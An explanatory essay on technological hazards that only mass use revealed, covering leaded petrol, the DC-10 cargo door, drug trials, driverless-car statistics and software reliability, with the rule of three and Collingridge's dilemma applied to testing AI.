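# Which hazards of past technologies were only discoverable through mass use, and what that implies for testing AI

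## What it means for a hazard to be discoverable only through mass use

A hazard is a way in which a product or its use can cause harm, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Manufacturers and regulators learn about hazards first through pre-release testing, which covers all the trials, certification tests and evaluations done before the public can use the product. After release, they rely on post-market surveillance, the organised collection of reports and statistics on harm. Cars, medicines, aircraft and the internet all had hazards that became known only after very large numbers of people had used them for years.

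A developer who could have found a hazard before release but didn't look for it was negligent. If no test could have found the hazard, a clean test result is weak evidence of safety, and users depend on how quickly someone notices the harm and whether anyone can still correct it. The same distinction applies to artificial intelligence (AI), where developers evaluate a model on a limited set of tasks and then offer it to the public.

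### Three classes of hazard

Past hazards fall into three classes.

| Class | Definition | Role of mass use | Everyday illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable hazard | Someone described it with reasons before release, or a test feasible at the time would have shown it | Not needed for discovery | A ladder with rungs that snap under an adult's weight |
| Rare or delayed hazard | Present in the product from the start, but too infrequent or too slow to show in any feasible test | Reveals the hazard | A flavouring that causes a severe allergic reaction in one eater in a million |
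| Scale-created hazard | Does not exist until many units or users act together, or until others adapt to them | Creates the hazard | Wet wipes that one household can flush safely, but that block the sewers when a whole city flushes them |

Mass use can reveal a hazard that already exists or create a new one, and the difference affects what a test can do. An allergen is already in the first jar sold, so a large enough trial would in principle find it. But a trial of flushed wipes in a single house will never produce a blocked city sewer, however long it runs, because one house's wipes aren't enough to block it. Predicting the blockage requires modeling the sewer or experimenting on a whole district.

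How people adapt to a technology is even harder to model. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson (2016), a professor of environmental law, gives the example that people drive more when their cars burn less fuel per mile, which undoes up to a third of the saving. He argues that risks depend most on people's responses when an innovation, such as the smartphone, provides a general capability with many possible uses. He expects AI, among other fields, to produce more risks of this kind.

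The classes can overlap, because whether a hazard is foreseeable depends on what people could know, not on how the harm arises. A drainage engineer might have predicted the blocked sewer, a hazard created by scale, from the behaviour of wet fibre and the number of households. Strictly speaking, a hazard is discoverable only through mass use if it is rare, delayed or scale-created and nobody had good reason to expect it beforehand.

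A pre-release hazard is harm that a product can do while its developer is still building it, testing it or using it in-house. Parson describes three episodes in which some experts feared that research itself might cause a catastrophe: the early recombinant-DNA experiments of the 1970s, later work to make lethal influenza viruses transmissible between mammals, and the construction of high-energy particle colliders. Evidence from customers could not have settled any of these disputes, because any danger would have come from the experiments themselves.

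The phrase "mass use" conflates many users, long use and realistic use. Having many users helps reveal rare harms, but it cannot replace time. If 1,000 people use a product for ten years and 10,000 people use it for one year, both groups supply 10,000 person-years, but only the smaller group can show a harm that takes five years to develop. Realistic use may require neither many users nor long periods. A dozen families using a new pressure cooker at home may show within a week that people force the lid open too early, which a technician following the manual never does. Even if that hazard is discovered only after a million sales, it was foreseeable, because watching a few households would have been enough to find it.

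### The feasibility test

In most cases, a hazard was discoverable only through mass use if no study that was feasible at the time, and that the developer could afford, would have shown it. A trial with several million volunteers would probably find the one-in-a-million allergy, but no food company could pay for such a trial. If someone later invents a cheap blood test that predicts the reaction, the hazard becomes foreseeable for the next company that uses the flavouring. A hazard can therefore move from one class to the other as methods improve and costs fall.

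The word "feasible" is hard to apply because a study finds only what its designers think of measuring. Parson distinguishes new technologies from new mechanisms of harm. A new kind of engine still emits combustion gases, which chemists and doctors already know a good deal about, so even a radical invention can have hazards that are easy to test for. Parson says that nearly all the most contentious environmental disputes of the past half century involved a mechanism of harm that scientists had only just identified. In such a case, the instruments for a test may have existed, but nobody had a reason to use them on the product. Such a hazard should count as foreseeable only if there is evidence that somebody was already using the method for a similar purpose.

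Courts ask a related question when they decide whether a defendant was negligent. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, set out the formula that the American judge Learned Hand gave in 1947. A defendant is liable for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the injury and L the size of the loss. If a precaution costs $100,000 a year and would prevent a loss of $1 million, the defendant should take it whenever the yearly probability of the loss exceeds 10%. The same arithmetic justifies expensive tests for mass products. A hazard that kills one user in 100,000 will probably kill nobody among 1,000 users, but it will kill about a hundred among ten million. Hand's formula needs an estimate of P, however, and the feasibility test asks whether anyone could have obtained one.

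European product law comes closer to that question. Under Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on defective products, a manufacturer can generally escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. What a study would have cost is not part of the test. The directive also treats developers of software, including AI systems, as manufacturers, according to the regulatory news service DataGuidance. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's page on *Directive 2024/2853*.

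### Hindsight and dated evidence

Anyone who applies the feasibility test to the past already knows how things turned out, which can distort the answer. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Once people know an outcome, they overestimate how likely it was and how well they or others could have predicted it.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) reports Baruch Fischhoff's founding experiments on hindsight bias. He gave students in Israel short accounts of four unfamiliar events, including a war between British troops and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account. Four other groups read the same account with an added sentence saying that one of four possible outcomes had happened, so most of these students received a false ending. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account. In all 24 comparisons, students gave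 an outcome a higher probability when they believed it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The mean estimate for a British victory was 34% among students who read no ending and 57% among those told that the British had won.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students who believed the British had won gave great weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after defeats, while those who believed the Gurkas had won gave it little. A historian reading a company's old files may likewise notice one memo warning of danger because a disaster followed, and overlook the memos about dangers that never materialised.

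Kamin and Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects judgements of negligence. They played 76 Stanford students a recorded hearing about a city that had to decide whether to pay a bridge operator through the winter as a precaution against floods. Of the 25 students who heard the case as a planning decision, 24% wanted to hire the operator. The other 51 heard almost the same evidence as a trial after a flood, and 57% of them held the city liable for not having hired one. In some of the trials, the judge warned about hindsight and asked the students to imagine other outcomes, but this made no detectable difference. The sample was small, the students decided alone rather than as a jury, and people may be more inclined to blame someone in a trial than in a planning meeting. Even so, the gap is large enough to matter when someone claims that a developer "should have known" about a hazard.

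It is less certain how strong the bias is in general. The replication record in FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work, of which one succeeded (in 2021, with 890 participants) and two failed (in 2024 and 2025). But *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a review of the wider literature, reports the bias in many experimental and real-world settings. According to the review, warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but having them reconstruct how matters looked at the time might help.

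Outcomes can be evidence about the earlier risk, and *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, criticises courts for failing to consider systematically whether they are. Fischhoff accepts such evidence where events repeat. A judge who has seen four nearly identical wars, two of them won by the Gurkas, may reasonably raise the estimate of the Gurkas' chances after another Gurka victory. Likewise, a run of similar accidents is good evidence that the risk was high all along, but not that the developer could have measured it before release.

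The claims "nobody knew" and "it was obvious" therefore both need dated evidence. To support "it was obvious", one needs a document from before the release that names the harm and gives reasons to expect it, or a record of a test method already in use that would have shown it. To support "nobody knew", one needs to search the places where such a warning would have appeared, and to have some grounds for thinking that the tests of the day would have missed the problem. The European Environment Agency has published two volumes of case histories on hazards to health and the environment, and found both real surprises and clear evidence that people often ignored. Slides on the second volume from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (CHE, 2013) list the questions that each history had to cover, starting with when the first plausible early warning appeared, where the knowledge came from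 and what arguments supported it.

### Collingridge's dilemma of control

By the time people discover a hazard, it may be hard to correct. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma, or the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, control has become, in his words, "costly and slow".

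*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's own example of the car. In 1908 the design and use of cars would have been simple to change, but Collingridge thought nobody could have predicted air pollution or the problems of lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the harm, but change was difficult because so much else had come to depend on the car. Collingridge called this growing interdependence entrenchment.

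Collingridge's dilemma is persuasive for hazards created by scale, where the harm depends on uses and habits that do not yet exist. It is much less persuasive for foreseeable hazards, and a claim that nobody in 1908 could have predicted a given effect needs evidence from the time. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, point out that Collingridge is not very specific about what counts as "early" and "late". Croy adds that ignorance comes in degrees, since forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the consequences of the electric car than anyone in 1908 could say about those of the petrol car.

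Parson concludes that several decades of environmental and safety regulation refute the most extreme form of the dilemma, although the tension between knowledge and control is real. Where the mechanism of harm was familiar, regulators often acted late but caught up. In civil aviation and nuclear power, strong control made up for limited knowledge because a few competent organisations could build in several layers of protection. He cautions that if the feared event is very rare, a few decades without a catastrophe may be too short a period to tell good management from luck.

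Collingridge agreed with the philosopher Karl Popper that error is unavoidable. He therefore did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem, and concluded that people should choose technologies whose mistakes they can correct. He called a decision corrigible if people can discover a mistake in it quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only minor damage that they can repair cheaply. In practice this means keeping several technical options open and preferring small units to large ones. Collingridge distrusted projects with long lead times, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the American space shuttle.

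Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend on it without some prediction of how frequent and serious the mistakes will be. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution, they could not have known how much to spend on monitoring it either. This is a good objection to Collingridge's claim that one can judge flexibility from the technology alone. It is weaker against the modest version that Croy himself prefers, in which developers pursue several designs at once and make sure that some of them are easy to correct. Liebert and Schmidt worry instead that anyone who applied Collingridge's criteria strictly might develop no new technologies at all.

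Genus and Stirling (2018) give the fullest appraisal in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. They find that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with Collingridge's remedies, and they think the remedies are more valuable. They particularly praise his insistence on flexibility, reversibility and openness to criticism, which means judging a technology by qualities people can observe now instead of by forecasts. But they note that he does not explain how to identify the people a technology will affect, or how to give them real influence over powerful interests. They also find his preference for small steps poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which seem to demand large and rapid ones.

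Corrigibility helps with hazards that only mass use can reveal to the extent that people discover them quickly. The argument that AI developers should release models gradually and learn from their use also depends on quick discovery. A rare harm that appears within days of use may surface early in a product's life, while a recall or redesign is still cheap. If a harm takes twenty years to develop, the developer may sell the product for that long before anyone has a reason to withdraw it, and the people who used it in the meantime cannot undo their exposure.

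## Calculation: how much a clean test can rule out

The size and length of a test determine in advance how much a clean result can rule out. This is why even a careful, well-funded developer can miss some hazards.

### The rule of three

Suppose a product harms each user with probability p, and that what happens to one user has no effect on the others. Each user escapes harm with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n people in a trial escape is

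(1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance of harm to each person, is 1 in 1,000, a trial of 100 people has a 90% chance of showing no harm. With 1,000 people the chance falls to 37%, and with 3,000 it falls to 5%.

The same expression gives the highest rate that a clean trial leaves open. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean result would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

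Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. By this "rule of three", if n independent trials show no harm, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A product with a true rate of 3/n would still show no harm in about 5% of such tests of n trials.

Medical researchers use the rule in reverse, to decide how many people to recruit. Onakpoya's *Rare adverse events in clinical trials* gives the standard example: if a medicine causes a serious reaction in 1 patient in 1,000, a trial needs 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. For a reaction in 1 patient in 10,000, it needs 30,000. One case may not persuade anybody, and a trial needs about 6,300 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least three cases of the 1-in-1,000 reaction.

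The number of people at risk depends on how many use the product after the trial. For a product with ten million users, the limits are as follows.

| People in a trial that found no harm | Highest rate still plausible | Users harmed at that rate, out of ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |

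These are upper limits, and the true number may be zero. In general, a clean trial of n people is consistent with up to 3N/n injuries among N users. To rule out more than three injuries, the trial would need as many people as there are users.

### Harms that also occur without the product

Onakpoya points out that the rule of three assumes the harm does not normally occur without the medicine. But many harms, such as heart attacks, also occur without it. To tell whether a trial has recorded more heart attacks than expected, researchers need a second group of people who don't take the drug. This group lets them measure the background rate, which is how often the harm occurs among non-users.

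If a harm affects 1% of people during the trial without the product and 1.1% with it, the product injures an extra 1 person in 1,000, as in the earlier example. In two groups of 3,000, the researchers should expect about 30 cases among non-users and 33 among users. Chance alone moves each count up or down by five or six, so the researchers could not tell three extra cases from random variation.

A larger trial helps because the expected difference grows in proportion to n, while the chance variation grows only with its square root. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

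n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the rate among non-users and p₂ the rate among users. The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.010 and p₂ = 0.011, the formula gives about 163,000 people in each group, or 326,000 in all. Without a background rate, 3,000 people would have had a better chance of showing the same hazard.

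The result depends heavily on how common the harm already is. If the background rate were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, roughly 9,000 people in each group would be enough to detect the same extra 1 in 1,000. A drug that causes a new kind of deformity is therefore much easier to catch than one that causes a few more heart attacks, even if both injure the same number of people. Researchers do run trials with tens of thousands of people, as they did for the later rotavirus vaccines, but usually because they have learned from an earlier product which harm to count.

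Among ten million users, the product in this example would cause 10,000 cases on top of the 100,000 that would have happened anyway. No doctor could tell from a single patient whether the product was the cause.

### Harms that take years to appear

Adding users to a trial cannot make up for running it too briefly. If a harm never appears before the third year of use, its probability within a one-year trial is zero, so the probability of a clean trial is (1 − 0)ⁿ = 1 for any number of users n.

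Drug regulators in Europe, the United States and Japan share a guideline, ICH E1, on how many patients a company should study before it sells a medicine for long-term use against a condition that is not life-threatening. The guideline recommends about 1,500 patients in total. *Clinical Trial Regulations Insufficient to Test Drugs Intended for Chronic Conditions* (Gaffney, 2013) reports that only 300 of them need to take the medicine for six months and only 100 for a year. By the rule of three, a clean record in 100 patients rules out only harms that affect more than 3% of patients within the year. The guideline acknowledges that such trials are not expected to characterise harms rarer than 1 in 1,000, and that some serious reactions may appear only after six months of treatment.

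Gaffney was reporting on a study of about 200 medicines that the European Union approved between 2000 and 2010. Companies tested those for chronic conditions on an average of 2,338 patients each, well above the guideline's total. But for 58% of these medicines, fewer than 1,000 patients had taken the product for a year. The researchers wanted regulators to require 1,000 to 1,500 long-term patients. If none of those patients had a particular harm in the first year, its highest plausible rate would be 0.3% or less, down from 3%. The researchers accepted that longer trials would make drugs more expensive and delay them. These trials would still not cover the second year of use.

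Researchers linked rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug sold as Avandia, to heart attacks only after millions of patients had taken it. Heart attacks are already common among people with diabetes, so according to the study, a trial able to settle whether the drug raises the risk would have to be enormous.

### Driving: the 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. They started from the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a trial, the rule of three gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously since 2009.

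The required test distance is shortest when no crashes occur. Once some do, the tester has to estimate the crash rate or compare it with that of human drivers, which takes more driving.

| What the miles have to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No events, so the rate is no higher than for human drivers | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
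| A rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock used 95% confidence throughout and, for the last row, an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the cars' death rate were only 5% lower than that of human drivers, showing the difference would take 215 billion miles. These figures are optimistic, because Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as exactly known and constant, although it had fallen by more than a third since 1994. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release, and recommended simulation, pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

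Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened its service to the public city by city. Ten years later, by the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo. On 24 September 2026, the company reported that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Its cars had about 3 crashes in the more serious category, where human drivers would have had about 58.

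The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, also found a large reduction. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compared only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of them per mile than human drivers. The rates for 2021 to 2024 were 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Detecting a difference this large takes far fewer miles than detecting a 20% improvement.

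Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. Human drivers at the 2013 national rate would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, which leaves little room to show an improvement. Humanoid Liability, a site that tracks such incidents, records that a Waymo car was involved in a fatal collision in San Francisco in January 2025. Under Kalra and Paddock's method, which does not consider fault, a single death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

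The evidence came from a service that started small and carried paying passengers. Kalra and Paddock were therefore right that a test fleet would not supply it before release. Learning from a gradual release worked for injuries because a crash is over in seconds and American rules require the company to report it.

### Software: one failure in a billion hours

Designers of aircraft controls and other life-critical systems have set much harder targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) gives the usual range as a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. In that paper, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli asked whether any amount of testing could show that a program meets such a target.

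Software doesn't wear out, so any fault is in the program from the first day and causes a failure when a particular input reaches it. But the inputs come from the outside world in an unpredictable order, so the failures look random, and the formula for drug trials applies again. If each input causes a failure with probability p, and the program receives K inputs an hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ.

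By the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Butler and Finelli chose a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, and calculated the average wait for the first failure. It would be 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side, though testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

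Extrapolating from the bugs engineers have already fixed does not avoid the long testing time. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on six programs in an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the twenty-third bug would take about 340,000 years. Running the tests faster than real time helps only with slow systems, and flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second. Even for a program that receives one input a minute, tested at a thousand times its normal speed, finding the last bug would take 19 to 66 years, depending on the program.

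Another strategy is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that if one fails, another can still work. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and do so independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. If one failure in a thousand is common to both versions, both will fail together once in 100 million hours, ten times as often as a target of one failure in a billion hours allows. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could show that the versions are independent enough, because the joint failures it would need to measure are too rare.

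Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the problem by asking what someone should believe after watching a program run without failure. Suppose that the observer starts with no reason to prefer one failure rate λ over another. After t hours without failure, the chance of another t hours without failure is

∫ t e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1/2

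with the integral taken over all rates from zero upwards. A clean run of a thousand hours thus justifies an even bet on the next thousand, and hardly any confidence about the next billion. Observers usually know something more, such as how carefully the team worked or how its earlier programs performed. Littlewood and Strigini examined those kinds of evidence too, and concluded that even in combination they fall well short of targets this high. A program might meet the target, or have no faults at all, without anyone being able to establish it.

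### What the formulas assume

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent and the rate of harm is constant. The rate is not constant for scale-created hazards, such as the sewer blocked by flushed wipes, because the probability of harm to one user depends on how many other people use the product. Even 3,000 clean trials in scattered households would therefore put no upper limit on the risk when a whole city flushes wipes.

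Milder forms of dependence between trials also weaken a test. Forecasts of rare AI behaviour start from the same formula, and a developer can run a million prompts on a model at little cost, but a million rewordings of one question count as far fewer than a million independent trials. Changes to the product weaken a test too. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because splitting them by release would leave too few for a comparison, so the total is weaker evidence about the newest release than its size suggests.

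The formulas also assume that test conditions resemble real use. This assumption fails for delayed hazards when people use a product for longer than the trial lasted. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the IIHS study covered no driving on freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes. The newspaper added that driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo answers that airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is inside, have fallen by a similar amount. Waymo's cities also have no appreciable snowfall, so even a perfect record there would be poor evidence about a winter in Minneapolis. Hazards that stay hidden for reasons like these are usually foreseeable. For example, a developer could drive the cars in snow before offering rides in it.

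Finally, the calculation assumes that researchers know which harm to count. This assumption is most likely to fail for rare or delayed hazards with an unfamiliar mechanism. Researchers could count everything instead, but if they compare 200 kinds of illness between two groups, and each comparison has a 5% risk of a false alarm, they should expect about ten false alarms. Tightening the standard enough to prevent that raises the sample in the earlier example from 163,000 people per group to about 420,000.

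A count can also leave out harm that the product helps cause. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV driver who tried to get around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's published comparison covers only crashes on surface streets in which something touches a Waymo.

Some dangerous behaviour doesn't show up in crash counts. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing, and the company issued a software recall in December 2025. In November 2026 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, after finding that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had fully installed the fix. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened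 a recall query*. An injury count would have given the cars a clean result, although anyone who knew why drivers have to stop for a school bus could have foreseen the hazard.

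## Written warnings: hazards that were described in advance

If somebody has already described a hazard, a developer can learn about it without a trial of 3,000 people. Dated letters, memos and minutes show that people described the dangers of leaded petrol and the DC-10 airliner's cargo door before most of the harm occurred. The early internet's engineers also left warnings, though the title of one suggests a different subject.

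### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s, Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which allowed more powerful cars. The fuel went on sale on 1 February 1923. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985), trace the warnings back to October 1922, when the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to A. M. Stimson, the Assistant Surgeon General, that the additive was "a serious menace to the public health". Clark reported several very serious cases of lead poisoning from its early production, and expected lead oxide dust to stay in the lowest layer of air on busy streets.

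Stimson wanted the US Public Health Service to run experiments. The director of the responsible division objected that the experiments would take perhaps a year and have little practical value, since ordinary use of the fuel would show whether it endangered people. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, then asked the chemical company DuPont whether anyone had considered the effects on public health. Midgley replied that nobody had collected experimental data, but that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect.

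General Motors later paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust. By the second half of 1924, the contract gave Ethyl, the company set up to sell the additive, the right to approve the bureau's papers before publication. In late October that year, five of the 49 workers at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant in New Jersey died, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. The bureau released its preliminary findings the day after the fifth death and reported that the fuel posed no danger to the public.

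Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, brought a calculation to the conference that Cumming called on 20 May 1925. The US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925) records his reasoning. Street air in New York contained about 1 part of carbon monoxide in 10,000, and exhaust from leaded petrol would carry about 1 milligram of lead for every 0.8 litres of carbon monoxide. A man breathing 4,000 litres of street air in ten hours would inhale 0.4 litres of carbon monoxide, and therefore

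0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 milligrams of lead

Henderson cited an estimate that 1 milligram of lead a day would almost certainly cause distinct lead poisoning. He assumed that all the lead left the exhaust pipe, though he acknowledged that some would stick in the muffler. But garage workers would inhale far more than pedestrians, and many painters and printers already carried lead in their bodies.

Alice Hamilton, professor of industrial medicine at Harvard, added that lead is a slow, cumulative poison that seldom produces striking symptoms. Employers might control it inside a factory, she said, "but how are you going to control the whole country?" An accident in the industry's own research showed how hard lead could be to contain. Robert Kehoe, the industry's scientific consultant, reported that his untreated guinea pigs had absorbed about as much lead as the treated ones, which he blamed on dust from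 cans of tetraethyl lead stored in the same room.

Defenders of leaded petrol pointed out that nobody had found a poisoned member of the public. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department argued that 27 months of sales should have been long enough to reveal cases. Rosner and Markowitz found that he was also consulting for Ethyl. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group, answered that she had heard of only 30 medical examinations among perhaps 50,000 men who handled the fuel. By the rule of three, even 30 clean examinations could not have ruled out a poisoning rate of 10%. Henderson doubted that one ordinary doctor in a thousand would recognise a mild case.

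Henderson also wanted to keep such substances off the market until someone had proved them harmless, while most public health officials thought it unfair to ban the fuel without definite proof of harm. Neither rule works well, because no trial can prove a product harmless, and if regulators wait for proof of harm from a slow poison, people will keep absorbing it for years.

The Surgeon General had no legal power to ban leaded petrol, but states and cities could, and New York City kept it off sale for more than three years. Ethyl suspended sales voluntarily while a committee of experts compared 252 drivers, garage workers and factory workers, some exposed to the fuel and some not. After seven months the committee found "no good grounds" for prohibition, provided that regulations controlled the fuel's distribution and use. It also warned that, with longer experience, even the slight storage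 of lead in the body it had observed might prove to cause chronic disease, and it urged the government to continue the research with public money.

The government never paid for further studies. Kehoe wrote that since the committee had found no evidence of immediate danger, the industry should pay for them, under the Public Health Service's supervision. He and other scientists employed by Ethyl then did the studies. The clean result of a short study thus became a reason not to pay for a long, independent one, although the committee had said that its study could not detect slow harm.

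Henderson predicted that leaded petrol would poison people so gradually that nearly everyone would be using it before the public and the government noticed. According to *Ethyl lead gas history*, fifty years passed before scientific, legal or regulatory challenges had any influence. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021, 98 years after the first sale.

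Clark had predicted the problems of lead in petrol by 1922, before the first sale, though Collingridge thought that nobody could have done so in 1908. The warnings were incomplete. Henderson's calculation concerned a grown man, but by 1985 researchers were linking leaded petrol to raised lead levels in the blood of city children. Still, the warnings were specific enough to justify the year of experiments that Stimson wanted.

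### The DC-10 cargo door

The rear cargo door of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 opened outwards, so air pressure inside the aircraft pushed against its latches. After an electric motor closed the latches, a ground worker pulled down a handle that slid pins behind them and shut a small vent. If the latches had not closed fully, the pins were supposed to block the handle and leave the vent open, which would stop the aircraft from pressurising. The cables that controlled the tail ran through the cabin floor above. If the door came off in flight, air pressure in the cabin could push the floor down into the hold and damage the cables.

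A cargo hatch blew off a DC-10 during certification tests in 1970, before the model carried passengers. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, knew about the failure and ordered a correction. The manufacturer and the FAA both had the test evidence, and either could have insisted on a door that nobody could close incorrectly.

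On 12 June 1972 the rear door of an American Airlines DC-10 came off near Windsor, Ontario, at 11,750 feet. The floor partly collapsed, and the crew lost most of their control over the tail. They landed the plane, and all 67 people on board survived. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc.* (1973), the door came off after a ground worker had forced its handle shut with his knee. In tests, about 120 pounds of force closed the handle and vent without the locking pins in place. It also bent the mechanism in a way that could turn off the warning light in the cockpit.

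In July 1972, the NTSB recommended a lock that made it physically impossible to close the handle unless the pins were engaged. It also recommended vents between the cabin and the hold, so that losing a door for any reason would put less pressure on the floor. The FAA's head, John Shaffer, replied the next day that airlines were inspecting and modifying the doors, but that complete venting might not be feasible.

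According to the FAA's later review, the agency had drafted an airworthiness directive that would have required airlines to modify the door. McDonnell Douglas proposed issuing service bulletins instead, and the FAA agreed without making the changes compulsory.

Dan Applegate was director of product engineering at Convair, the company that had built the DC-10's fuselage and doors. MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981* quotes his memo of 27 June 1972, in which he called it inevitable that DC-10 cargo doors would come open during the next 20 years and wrote, "I would expect this to usually result in the loss of the airplane." He sent the memo to J. B. Hurt, Convair's manager for the DC-10 programme, according to Design News' *Designed for Disaster*. Applegate's superiors could then have pressed McDonnell Douglas for a redesign or gone to the FAA.

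Applegate's forecast came true a little over 20 months later. On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door shortly after leaving Paris. The floor collapsed, the cables broke, and all 346 people on board died. Investigators found that the door lacked a support plate meant to prevent anyone from forcing the handle, although McDonnell Douglas had recorded that it fitted the plate.

According to the FAA's review, that false record makes it doubtful that a directive would have prevented the crash. This argument is reasonable for the door but much weaker for the floor, because larger vents or a stronger floor would have given some protection whether or not anyone had fitted the plate. Within days of the crash, the FAA made the door modifications compulsory, using bulletins from May to July 1972, as the NTSB (1974) noted in a letter. In 1975 the FAA ordered airlines to improve the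 floors of all wide-body aircraft in service so that they could survive the sudden opening of a large hole.

Mass use played almost no part in revealing this hazard. One test had exposed the weak door, and one flight had shown how its failure could disable the controls.

### Two memos from the early internet

Engineers working on the ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, circulated their ideas in numbered memos called Requests for Comments (RFCs). *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care* (RFC 602; Metcalfe, 1973) gave three reasons why the network was vulnerable to break-ins. Many people chose passwords that were easy to guess, such as their initials. Outsiders could dial in through some access points without identifying themselves, and the phone numbers were widely known. Some people also enjoyed breaking into other people's systems.

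Metcalfe reported incidents as well as predicting them. At least two major computers had crashed under suspicious circumstances in recent weeks, and two Los Angeles high school students had obtained a powerful password on a third. Any site could have checked his first point in an afternoon by trying to guess its users' passwords. Two decades before the public came online in large numbers, site managers could have required better passwords, and the network's operators could have asked callers to identify themselves.

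In RFC 706, *On the Junk Mail Problem*, Jon Postel (1975) worried that a "malfunctioning Host", meaning a faulty computer, might send so many messages that the receiving computer wasted its processing time rejecting them. The network had no way for a computer to refuse messages from a particular source, and he proposed adding one. The title makes the RFC easy to misread as a warning about advertising, which Postel wasn't discussing, and a writer at CircleID credits him with predicting blacklists and limits on how much mail a sender may send.

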